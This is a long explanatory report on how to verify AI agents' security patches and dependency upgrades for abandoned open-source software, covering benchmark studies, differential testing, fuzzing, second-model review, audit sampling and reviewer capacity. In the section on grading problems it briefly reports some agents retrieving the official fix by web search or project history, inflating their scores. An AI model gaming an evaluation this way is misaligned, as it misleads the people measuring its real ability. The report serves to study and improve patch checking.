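A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. In 21 cases the difference came from something extra in the tool's patch, and in four from something it had left out. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check that did this, but the AI tool's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so SymPy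 then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

Those tools are now old. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), an agent received a diagnosis of each bug's cause before it wrote a patch. Researchers checked a random sample of 50 of its patches that passed the tests and found that 43 behaved like the developers' own. The other seven did not, a rate of 14%. That is about half of PatchDiff's rate, but the methods differed, and with a sample of 50 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

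*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) offers only weak support for the common explanation that agents make unnecessary edits. Agents' patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers' patches, but only 1.09 times as many outside the test files. By the study's measure, about 11% of the code in an agent's patch was unnecessary, compared with 14% for developers on the same tasks. Agents may therefore do more damage through edits they consider necessary than through needless ones.

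PatchBench has the best evidence on security patches. Shen and colleagues ran each patched program on many harmless inputs and compared its output with that of a correctly patched version. On average, 83.1% of the agents' patches stopped the supplied attack, but agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when the researchers also checked for related attacks and changed behaviour. The best agent stopped 97.2% of the attacks and solved 59.2% of the tasks.

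Without the comparison of outputs, the average would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. So about 15% of the patches that passed every other check, including the project's own tests, still changed the program's output on harmless input. The researchers inspected all 18 such patches from Codex and found no false alarms. The rate is probably lower for simpler flaws, because the researchers chose flaws whose correct fix was somewhere other than where the program crashed.

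### Changes that arrive with an upgrade

An upgrade can change a program's behaviour even if nobody edits the program's own code. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a library's interface from changes to its behaviour. If a new version removes a function, the program usually fails with an error naming the missing function, but if the function is still there and does something different, the program may keep running without an error.

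One reported case involves a chat plugin that organises polls about where to get coffee. It called a function in lodash, a popular JavaScript library, to pick three random venues from a list. In the newer version, the function ignores the requested number and returns a single venue, which the plugin can't handle, so the list of candidates ends up empty. Six of the plugin's tests failed, but none of the error messages mentioned lodash. Without those tests, the first sign of the problem would have been a poll with no choices.

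Reading about the changes beforehand is of limited help because many are undocumented. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 27.7% of the incompatible behaviour changes found were documented. Reading the code is also hard, because the median difference between the two library versions in their collection of 100 broken upgrades was 115,866 lines. Their method runs the failing test with both versions, looks for library calls that return different values, and gives the agent the most likely cause. This raised the success rate of two inexpensive models by up to 17%. In most of the failed attempts without this help, the agent never identified the function responsible.

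Agents also vary widely in how much they investigate. *Update from Hell* (2026) covers ten combinations of agent and model on 203 upgrades. Depending on the combination, agents consulted documentation or release notes for 18 to 120 of the upgrades and ran tests for 115 to 197.

Chen and colleagues included a case only if at least one test failed after the upgrade, so their collection can't show how common silent changes are. An abandoned package may have no test that would fail, so the one-line edit that lets it use a newer dependency could silently change its behaviour.

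### Why abandoned code is worse

Feathers observes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that any project with users has help staying compatible, because people complain, usually quickly, when something breaks. An abandoned package has lost this protection, since nobody reads the complaints and some users may not bother to send any. The Debian case suggests that even when a project is active, someone who has seen the symptoms may not report them.

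There is also nobody to ask which oddities are intentional. A strange line might be a mistake, a workaround for one customer's printer, or support for files from 1985, and the code can look the same in all three cases. Wang and colleagues couldn't settle 51 of their 77 cases even though they had the original request, the tests and the developers' own fix. An agent working on an abandoned package has no developers' fix to compare with. Old commit messages and closed issues sometimes explain an oddity, so the agent should read them before it edits anything.

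When the history doesn't help, it is safer to keep every odd behaviour that can stay without leaving the flaw open, even if it looks like a mistake. Sometimes the odd behaviour is itself the flaw, and the release notes should tell users that they will lose something they relied on. Estimating *b*, the chance of breakage in the decision rule, from complaints after the fix will give too low a figure for a package whose users have nobody to complain to.

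## Checking agent patches at scale

Agents can write thousands of patches in a night, so most of the decisions about which ones are safe to release have to be automated. An oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program behaves correctly, such as running a test or replaying an attack. No practical oracle can check everything about a security patch, so people combine several.

*The bug fix paradox*, Kiro's post about the Amazon coding tool of the same name, divides a program's possible inputs into those that meet a bug condition, C, and those that don't. A patch should change what the program does for inputs that meet C and preserve its behaviour for all others. In the weather-station parser, names longer than 64 bytes meet C. The agent's patch handled all of those correctly but also changed the result for names of exactly 64 bytes, which don't meet C. Replaying an attack tests only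 inputs that meet C, so it could not have caught that mistake.

### Clean build, attack replay and existing tests

The easiest check is a clean build, compiling the patched program on a fresh machine with nothing left over from the agent's earlier attempts. A successful build shows that the code compiles and that other people can build it, but it doesn't test what the program does. For an abandoned project, someone may first have to find the old compiler and dependency versions. Once they have saved a working setup, further builds take very little effort.

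The next step is to replay the attack, ideally several times because some flaws depend on timing. This requires a working attack, which many old CVEs come without, and it tests only one input.

A program can produce variants of the attack by altering it and keeping every altered copy that still triggers the flaw in the old version. Shen and colleagues did this for PatchBench with two fuzzers, running each for ten minutes per flaw. One fuzzer followed the original attack's path through the code before branching off and found a median of 33 new variants. The other, an ordinary fuzzer, contributed a median of 4. Making variants requires only a build and one working attack, so there is little reason to leave them out.

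The project's existing tests show whether the patch preserved the behavior the project's developers thought to test. In an old project, some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as relying on a website that no longer exists. It therefore helps to run the tests on the old version first and look only for those that passed before and fail now. If a package has no tests, a poorly designed pipeline will record zero failures and count that as a pass.

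### Stopping the crash and fixing the bug

Many researchers grade AI patches with only these checks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) examines what the checks miss, and Pogorelec (2026) describes the study in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, an article for Help Net Security. Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 old flaws from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that the developers had added with each real fix. They had three generations of Anthropic's models patch the flaws without seeing the attacks, then ran each attack ten times.

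| Model | Attack blocked | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

One of the flaws was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. Calling `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty array as the second endpoint, crashed PHP. A cautious patch could check that both endpoints are text just before the function reads them as text, and throw an error if they aren't. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects valid calls that combine a number with a number written as text, such as `range(9.9, '0')`. Only the test that PHP's developers added with their own fix reveals this problem.

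Replaying the attack was a weak check on Opus 4.7's patches. Of its 112 patches, 101 blocked the attack, and 68 of those also passed the developers' new tests. Of the 44 patches that failed the new tests, 33 (75%) had blocked the attack. If the new tests are right, 61% of all the patches were good, compared with 67% of those that passed the replay. The existing tests helped even less, since only six patches failed them.

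Le and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at suppressing symptoms but no better at writing patches that pass the developers' tests. Their figures don't support this well. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the share of patches that blocked the attack rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share that passed the developers' tests rose by 16.9. They also call a patch that blocks the attack but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because blocking the known attack gains time as long as nobody marks the flaw as fixed.

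Strict tests can also fail good patches. giovannigatti (2026), who tested five models on 20 real CVEs, found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' own. Correcting the tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 points. In Le and colleagues' work, one agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber, then edited a test file that the Fiber developers' new test also changed. The two edits clashed, so the tests never ran and the pipeline recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. A patching programme should record checks that didn't run separately from patches that failed.

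Some agents had also found the answer. One used web search to fetch the official fix, and another found an earlier, nearly identical fix in the project's history. Searching the history is sensible when repairing software, but it inflates a test score. An unfixed flaw in an abandoned package has no official fix. Pogorelec suggests asking vendors whether their success rate covers more than stopped crashes, whether the agent had access to the web or the project's history, what instructions it had about building and testing, and how they counted timeouts and errors in the pipeline.

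The instructions an agent receives can change its score a lot. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the projects, the number of blocked attacks on the 25 C and C++ flaws rose from 18 to 23, but the number of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 7 to 9. A working build is still essential for an abandoned package, but it seems to help an agent stop a crash more than understand what the code is for.

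### Vul4Py's paired tests

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 flaws from 60 Python projects. Each flaw comes with an attack test, which must fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one, and the project's ordinary tests, which must pass on both. Bui and colleagues tested six AI systems, most running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

Across all six, 119 patches passed the attack test, and 104 of these also passed the ordinary tests. Two of the researchers compared the 104 with the developers' fixes and judged 98 (94%) equivalent. If the 15 that failed the ordinary tests were all bad, screening with those tests raised the share of good patches from 82% to 94%. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 15 may have been good patches that failed only because a test was fragile.

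The 94% is much better than Le and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because Vul4Py's attack tests came from the developers' own fixes. Those tests include the kind of knowledge that the `range()` test added in the PHP case. The agents could also run both sets of tests as they worked, and they knew which lines the developers had changed. None of this is available for an abandoned package with an unfixed flaw. Pairing an attack test with function tests is still the right design, but someone has to write the tests, and 94% overestimates how well they will work.

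Google uses similar automatic checks on OSS-Fuzz patches, and for now its engineers review the patches too. Le and colleagues' results also suggest that Google should add stronger automatic checks before it ends that review.

### When one agent writes the patch and the tests

An agent can write new tests for a package without knowing the correct output. In property-based testing, the agent states a rule that should hold for all inputs. For example, saving a record and loading it again should return the same record. The computer then searches for an input that breaks the rule. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers such rules from a program's code and documentation, runs the tests, and examines each failure before reporting a bug. They ran it on 100 popular Python packages.

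New tests need a working build and enough code or documentation to infer the rules from. They can't catch anything that the agent has misunderstood, which becomes serious when the same agent wrote the patch. In the weather-station example, the agent mistakenly assumed that every name needed a spare byte for an end marker. It could easily write a test based on the same assumption, checking that the program rejects a 64-byte name, and the faulty patch would pass.

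People often have one agent both write a fix and test it because this is convenient. OpenAI's instructions for its Codex agent describe a single run that scans a change for flaws, fixes them, writes regression tests and verifies the result. Some evidence suggests that combining these jobs doesn't reduce output. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) reports that when an agent wrote a fix together with a test that reproduces the bug, it produced such tests for at least as many bugs as a specialised agent did, with no fewer plausible fixes. But "plausible" in this field usually means that a fix passes the available tests, so the finding doesn't show how often the fix and the test contain the same mistake.

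Checking new tests against the old version of the program can expose many shared mistakes. Under Vul4Py's rule, a new test must be either an attack test, which fails on the old version and passes on the new one, or a function test, which passes on both. The bad weather-station test fails on the old version because that version accepts 64-byte names, so it can only be an attack test. But a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as they happen, finds no error when the old version runs on a 64-byte name. The test describes neither an attack nor existing behaviour, so it should be thrown out and the patch should be reviewed again.

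It is also safer to have a different agent write the tests, using only the flaw report and the old code, before anyone writes the patch.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Differential testing means running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The old version supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them down. This makes it especially useful for abandoned software, where the people who knew what the outputs should be have left.

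It works only if both versions build and the inputs are realistic. Users may be willing to share their files, and other files may be attached to old bug reports or included in the tests of dependent projects. The comparison should cover everything a user could notice, including the contents of output files. Some output varies between runs of the same version, for example because it contains the time, so Shen and colleagues ran their reference version three times and discarded inputs whose output changed.

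The number of inputs matters too. If a patch changes the result for one input in 1,000, comparing the versions on 300 random inputs has a 74% chance of missing the change. With 3,000 inputs, the chance drops to 5%. But the inputs people have saved are rarely a random sample. If nobody contributes a file from 1985, the comparison won't test how the patch handles files with 64-byte names, no matter how many recent files it includes.

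PatchBench's results for Codex, the best agent it tested, show what each check contributed. Codex attempted 213 tasks, and 126 of its patches passed every check. Shen and colleagues reviewed the patches by hand and found that 7.1% of those that passed fixed only part of the flaw, which leaves about 117 good patches. The table is based on the assumption that the checks rejected no good patches.

| Checks passed so far | Patches left | Share that are good |
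|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 55% |
| Supplied attack | 207 | 57% |
| Variants of the attack | 174 | 67% |
| Existing tests, and no new memory errors on harmless inputs | 144 | 81% |
| Correct output on harmless inputs | 126 | 93% |

These flaws were unusually hard, so the percentages would probably be higher for an ordinary set. For the bottom row, Shen and colleagues compared each patch with a correct patch, but a real programme would have only the old version to compare it with. A correct fix sometimes changes results on harmless inputs, as it did in the mruby case, so a difference from the old version is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the patch is wrong.

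### Fuzzing

Fuzzing needs a small program that passes inputs to the package. An abandoned package may not have one, but models can now write one. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how a model set up a custom fuzzing campaign for zlib, a widely used compression library. According to Trail of Bits, this used to take skilled researchers weeks.

If a patched program survives a long fuzzing run with a sanitizer, it probably has few easily reached memory errors. But a fuzzer normally detects only crashes and sanitizer errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, where a program violates the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways to find logic bugs with AI models, and the simplest ones worked best.

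A fuzzer runs so many inputs that it would probably try a 64-byte station name within minutes. The patched program would reject the file without crashing, so the fuzzer would not report a problem. If it also ran the old version on each input and compared the results, it would report the difference immediately. Fuzzing a patch is therefore much more useful when combined with differential testing, which adds little computation.

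### The tests of dependent projects

A package's dependents have their own tests, many of which run the package's code. Before releasing a new compiler, Rust's developers use it to build and test a large collection of public Rust packages, a process they call a crater run. In *A GitHub for maintainers*, Nesbitt (2026) says he currently learns that he has broken a thousand projects when a thousand people complain. He wants code-hosting sites to offer every library the equivalent of a crater run before a release, using a sample of its dependents.

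This check can make up for missing tests in an abandoned package, because many of its dependents may still have active developers. It would have caught the lodash change that broke the coffee-poll plugin's tests. The tests should run with both the old and the new version of the package, so that nobody blames the patch for tests that were already failing.

Running the tests takes a lot of computing. If a package has 1,000 public dependents and each test suite takes five minutes, one run takes about 83 hours on a single machine, or 50 minutes on a hundred. A crater run doesn't cover private programs, or uses of the package that the public dependents don't test. The rainfall researcher's script isn't in any registry, so her averages would still be wrong.

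### Review by a second model

Having a second model read the patch often costs a few dollars and needs only the project's code. It can check for problems that nobody has an input or a test for. But the result is an opinion, and a favourable one proves little, as the unreliable AI grading in the FLAWED study showed.

Having a different model check a patch from the one that wrote it may help catch errors. The internet company Cloudflare recommends using one model to find vulnerabilities and an entirely different one to validate them, because a single model tends to analyze code the same way each time. The same reasoning applies to patches, though two models trained on much of the same public code may still miss some of the same errors.

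Google uses several agents to patch Chrome. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, one agent writes candidate patches, a critic agent chooses among them, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, but AppSec Santa criticizes the company for not publishing how many fixes broke something or how often the critic rejected a patch. Without those numbers, it is hard to know how much the critic contributes.

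Trail of Bits also separates patching from searching for regressions. It has published two add-ons for coding agents, patching-bugs and regression-hunt, so that engineers can delegate both tasks. The company has good reason to want a separate search, because it later found regressions in up to one in six merged Patch the Planet changes, and both its own engineers and the projects' maintainers had missed them.

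A second model is most useful when its task is to find an input on which the old and new versions behave differently. An automated test can then run both versions on that input, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. If the model finds no such input, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Proving that two versions agree

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a computer can check step by step. Unlike a test, it can cover every possible input. For the weather-station patch, the proof would need to show that the new program gives the same result as the old one for every file whose station name is at most 64 bytes long. The proof would fail for the agent's patch when the name is exactly 64 bytes long, and that case would reveal the mistake.

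Such proofs used to require rare experts and a lot of time. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. These proofs concern the security of one version of each library. They don't show that a patched version otherwise behaves like the old one, but an agent that can write them could plausibly try to prove that for a small package.

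A proof doesn't depend on old tests or recorded inputs, so it suits abandoned code. But someone has to state the bug condition exactly. If the agent that wrote the patch also states that the flaw affects names of 64 bytes or more, it can prove that its faulty patch changes nothing for shorter names. So a person should read the bug condition, even if nobody reads the proof.

### How much a second check adds

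The value of a check depends on how many good and bad patches it passes:

share of good patches after the check = *g* × *h* / (*g* × *h* + (1 − *g*) × *m*)

where

- *g* is the share of patches that are good before the check
- *h* is the share of good patches that pass
- *m* is the share of bad patches that pass

Suppose agents write 10,000 patches, 60% of them good, and a check passes 98% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then 5,880 good and 1,200 bad patches pass, so 83% of the passing patches are good. The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same pass rates.

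| Second check | Good patches left | Bad patches left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,880 | 1,200 | 83% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 5,762 | 360 | 94% |
| Passes 65% of the bad patches that passed the first | 5,762 | 780 | 88% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 5,880 | 1,200 | 83% |

Asking the same model to review a patch twice could be close to the bottom row. Different kinds of check are more likely to make different mistakes. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with an AI system that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25% overlap. Dedicated experiments put the overlap at about 60%. By either estimate, each method found many flaws that the other missed. The comparison covered finding flaws, not judging patches, but it is a good argument for using both kinds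 of check.

Anyone running a patching programme can measure whether two checks make the same mistakes by putting known bad patches through both. Suppose each check passes 60 of 200 bad patches. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 18 should pass both. If nearly 60 do, the second check isn't worth paying for, because it catches almost nothing that the first misses.

The starting share of good patches matters just as much. On 20 October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) announced Wheeler's guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Wheeler advises developers not to assume AI can fix every vulnerability correctly, and stresses that blocking an attack isn't a full repair. He considers AI good at fixes of one line or a few neighbouring lines, but weak where a fix depends on complex local context. The guide describes 2026 models, and newer ones may need less caution.

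If 26% of patches are good, as in FLAWED, only 53% of those that pass one check with the pass rates above will be good. Adding a second check whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's raises that share to 79%. Following Wheeler's distinction, a programme could require an extra check whenever a fix touches several files or functions.

Each further check also rejects some good patches. Three independent checks at these rates would leave a set of patches that is 98% good, but would discard 353 of the original 6,000 good ones. That loss is reasonable if an agent can easily try again.

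### Auditing a random sample

These calculations depend on pass rates that nobody knows exactly, so experts should examine a random sample of the patches that passed every check. If 1% of those patches are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of containing no bad ones. So if the experts find nothing wrong in 300 patches, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the patches that passed are bad, which could still mean 100 bad patches among 10,000.

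If a sample contains no bad patches, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad patches is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean audits, which is a lot of expert time. If the experts find one bad patch among 300, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit also assumes that the experts recognise every bad patch they check. If they miss 30% of them, the true rate of bad patches could be as high as about 1.4% even when an audit of 300 finds none. The rate could also be much higher within a small group of patches. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patches are for programs that process medical images. A random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of these, and even if all 15 are fine, up to 18% of the group could be bad. The programme should separately audit any group where mistakes would be especially harmful.

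### A minimum set of checks

A patch changes a few lines, an upgrade can change behaviour anywhere the program uses the dependency, and a rewrite replaces everything. The table gives a reasonable minimum level of checking for each.

| Check | Patch | Upgrade | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean build | Yes | Yes | On every supported platform |
| Attack replay | The reported attack and its variants | Attacks that the upgrade should stop | Every known attack on the old program |
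| Existing tests | All | All | All, with none skipped or weakened |
| New tests by an agent that hasn't seen the new code | Changed functions and the code that calls them | Every use of the dependency | Every feature that has no test |
| Old and new versions on recorded inputs | At least 300 | At least 3,000 | As many as people can collect |
| Old and new versions on fuzzed inputs | An hour | A night | A week |
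| Tests of dependent projects | The most popular dependents | All public dependents | All public dependents |
| Review by a different model | Yes | Yes | Yes, one component at a time |

Testing 300 random inputs gives a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 1% of inputs, and testing 3,000 gives the same chance of noticing one that affects 0.1%. The fuzzing times are rough guesses and should be longer for programs that read files from untrusted sources. A formal proof isn't part of the minimum, but it is worth trying for small pieces of code that handle such files.

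Some abandoned packages can't meet these requirements. If nobody can find recorded inputs, more fuzzing and a cautious staged rollout can partly compensate. If no attack exists, an agent should try to write one, because without one nobody can be sure the patch fixes anything. If the old version won't build, there is nothing to compare the new one with, so an upgrade or a rewrite would be largely guesswork.

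## Where human review runs out

Automatic checks can't settle every case, so somebody still has to read the patches for the most sensitive code, audit a sample of the rest and decide what to do when two checks disagree. Few people can do this. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two maintainers.

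The amount of work reaching human reviewers is growing quickly. The Apache Software Foundation, which is behind many widely used server programs, ran full security scans on 230 of its repositories in three days in August 2026 (*Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 2026). Agents opened over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026).

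### Project Glasswing's counts

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software with its Mythos models before attackers do. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of this work. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Flaws | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, most of them unchecked |
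| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | Six firms try to reproduce each flaw |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also counts bugs already reported and bugs the maintainer may never fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's check and 3,225 without one |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Any response to the report |
| Patched | 629 | Includes patches from maintainers who never replied |

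First, there are too few people to check the findings. The firms have checked 17% of them, and Anthropic describes human triage as the rate-limiting step. Anthropic also has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet reported because it lacks the capacity.

The second shortage is of maintainers, who have patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. By 22 May they had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 flaws. Since then they have received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws has risen from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The true rate may be somewhat better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that some totals fell between October and November because many reported flaws turned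 out to be duplicates, so some maintainers had presumably read about the same bug twice.

The two Glasswing figures that press reports often paired in May, over 10,000 flaws found and 97 patched, cover different software. The 97 were flaws of any severity in open-source projects, according to the dashboard figures quoted in Coopersmith's security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The 10,000 were high-severity or critical flaws that about 50 partner organisations had found, mostly in their own products, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, so the partners had patched more than 97.

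The dashboard also has problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared an earlier version with Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every report is rated urgent, a maintainer can't use the rating to decide which to read first.

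Even with those doubts, the gap between finding and fixing flaws is too large to be the result of miscounting. The gap is much smaller where people repair their own code. Companies using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, largely, Anthropic says, because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. Some of the volunteers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

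### Sending fewer, better reports

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking before they contacted anyone. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news story, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw and worked out a fix (商傳媒, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026). By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of those fixes.

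A fix rate of 56% is far better than Glasswing's 12%, but it took a lot of expert time. The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks, which works out to about one hour per report if one person did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. The projects also had active maintainers with funding from GitHub, so the pilot can't show how well this works when nobody is there to receive a report. Even with those maintainers, three-quarters of the fixed flaws were still waiting for a release.

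Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, went further and sent patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the first week produced 64 pull requests and 51 public issues across 19 projects, and that maintainers had already merged 37 of the pull requests. Dozens of engineers had cleared their schedules, so the public result was at most one or two merged changes per engineer. That figure leaves out the many reports sent through private channels, but it includes some changes that added tests or features instead of fixing flaws.

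The engineers checked every security finding by hand before a maintainer saw it. OpenAI considers this step essential because its models also produce many false positives. Both programmes therefore save maintainers time by using other experts' time. That is a good trade, since a company can hire more security engineers but can't hire more people who have known a library for fifteen years. Someone still has to pay the engineers, though, and they are in limited supply too.

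Trail of Bits found that simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports, especially if they compare the affected lines of code. False positives and exaggerated severity are harder to detect. The project's own definition of a security flaw again helped most, along with a file instructing AI models to read it.

### Is judging a patch as hard as writing one?

AI patches cost $2 to $3 per attempt in the FLAWED study, not counting the effort of confirming that they work. 1Password calls this confirmation "itself a nontrivial task". It might even require as much understanding as writing the patch, in which case agents would save reviewers hardly any work.

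Reviewing a patch sometimes takes as much knowledge as writing it. In the mruby case, an agent added a sensible-looking check where the program crashed, but the fault was in the compiler. To see that the check was wrong, a reviewer had to know how the compiler should pack arguments, and anyone who knew that could have written the right fix. Understanding the problem also seems to take up much of the time in practice. An ImageMagick maintainer in the MDASH pilot used to need 30 to 60 minutes to understand a security report before starting on a fix, according to 商傳媒. When Trail of Bits reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. They already knew the code, so ready-made patches would have saved them little time.

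But good evidence can replace some of that understanding. Suppose an agent submits the correct check for the weather-station parser, `n > sizeof name`, along with the attack file and a small program that tries every possible name length on both versions. The results agree for every length up to 64 and differ only above that, where the old version overwrites memory. A reviewer can read one line of code, rerun the program and be fairly confident within ten minutes. If the agent had submitted the faulty `>=` version, the program would also have shown a difference at exactly 64, and the reviewer could have spotted it without knowing anything about old stations that padded their names.

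So a patch is easy to review if its intended effect is narrow and a computer can test for it, and hard to review if the reviewer has to work out what the program ought to do. The difficulty also depends on the type of flaw. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode compares two common website flaws. SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, often has a standard fix that is easy to automate. Cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, may be exploitable in several ways, and closing them all can take more context or a person's judgement.

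A written explanation from the agent is much weaker evidence than a test, because a model can explain a bad patch as convincingly as a good one. The person who submits the patch may not be able to explain it either. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that many people who now submit AI-found flaws can't answer a maintainer's follow-up questions.

Reviewers can usually skip patches that fail a package's tests. METR had maintainers review 31 patches for 27 issues from a benchmark and found that its tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The benchmark's creators had removed bad tests by hand, so an old package's tests will probably reject more good patches. Even so, an agent can easily retry after a failure, and reviewers' time is better spent on patches that passed.

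### How many fixes five engineers could handle

In *The Maintainer of Last Resort*, Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, estimates what it would take to fix flaws that no maintainer will handle. He assumes that most reports arrive with a patch, that automation builds and publishes the result, and that a person needs about two hours per fix. Under those assumptions, five engineers could deliver 1,000 to 2,000 fixes a year. If they had to write most of the fixes themselves, they would deliver a few hundred. He calls both figures wild guesses.

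At two hours each, 1,000 to 2,000 fixes take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. Five people work roughly 9,000 hours a year, so the estimate sensibly leaves more than half their time for other duties. How far the total falls depends on how many of the supplied patches are bad:

fixes per year = *H* / (*r* + *s* × *w*)

where

- *H* is the number of hours available for fixes
- *r* is the time to review one patch
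- *s* is the share of patches that the reviewer has to rewrite
- *w* is the time to write a fix

Suppose the team has 3,000 hours, a review takes two and writing a fix takes ten.

| Share of patches to rewrite | Fixes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 600 |
| 50% | 429 |
| All | 250 |

On these assumptions, raising the share of good patches from 70% to 90% would add 400 fixes a year, as many as hiring three or four more engineers would. Automatic checks that achieve this would be a very good investment.

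Lorenc expects a five-person team to cost $2 million to $4 million a year. Under his optimistic estimate, each fix would therefore cost $1,000 to $4,000, several hundred times the price of having an agent write a patch.

Maintainers haven't acknowledged 1,452 of Glasswing's reports, which gives some idea of the demand. Not all of the affected projects are abandoned, since some reports are recent and some maintainers fix flaws without replying. Lorenc's team would need about a year to handle every report at two hours each, and around six years if it had to write all the fixes. Many other groups are also looking for flaws.

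### What happens when 200 patches arrive and 50 leave

Suppose agents submit 200 patches a week and reviewers can handle 50, so the backlog grows by 150 a week. If reviewers take patches in order of arrival, each new patch waits behind the whole backlog.

| Weeks since the start | Patches waiting | Wait for a patch arriving now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 12 weeks |
| 13 | 1,950 | 39 weeks |
| 26 | 3,900 | 78 weeks |
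| 52 | 7,800 | 3 years |

Rejected patches increase the backlog. If reviewers send back 15 of the 50 patches they review each week and agents resubmit them the same day, only 35 leave the queue each week, and the backlog after a year is 8,580. Patches also go out of date while they wait. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Reviewing all 200 patches would take 400 hours a week. If a person can do 20 hours of careful review a week, the work would need twenty full-time reviewers, and agents could easily double the number of patches the following month. A programme in this position will leave three-quarters of its patches unreviewed. It should choose which ones to review, because otherwise its staff will review whichever arrive first.

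### How bad patches win approval

Reviewers with a growing queue can also read faster, which is tempting because the queue then shrinks. Suppose 10% of the 200 patches are bad, and the team has 100 hours a week. A careful two-hour review catches 80% of bad patches, and a half-hour skim catches 30%. (All these figures are invented.)

| | 50 careful reviews | 200 quick reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Bad patches among those reviewed | 5 | 20 |
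| Bad patches caught | 4 | 6 |
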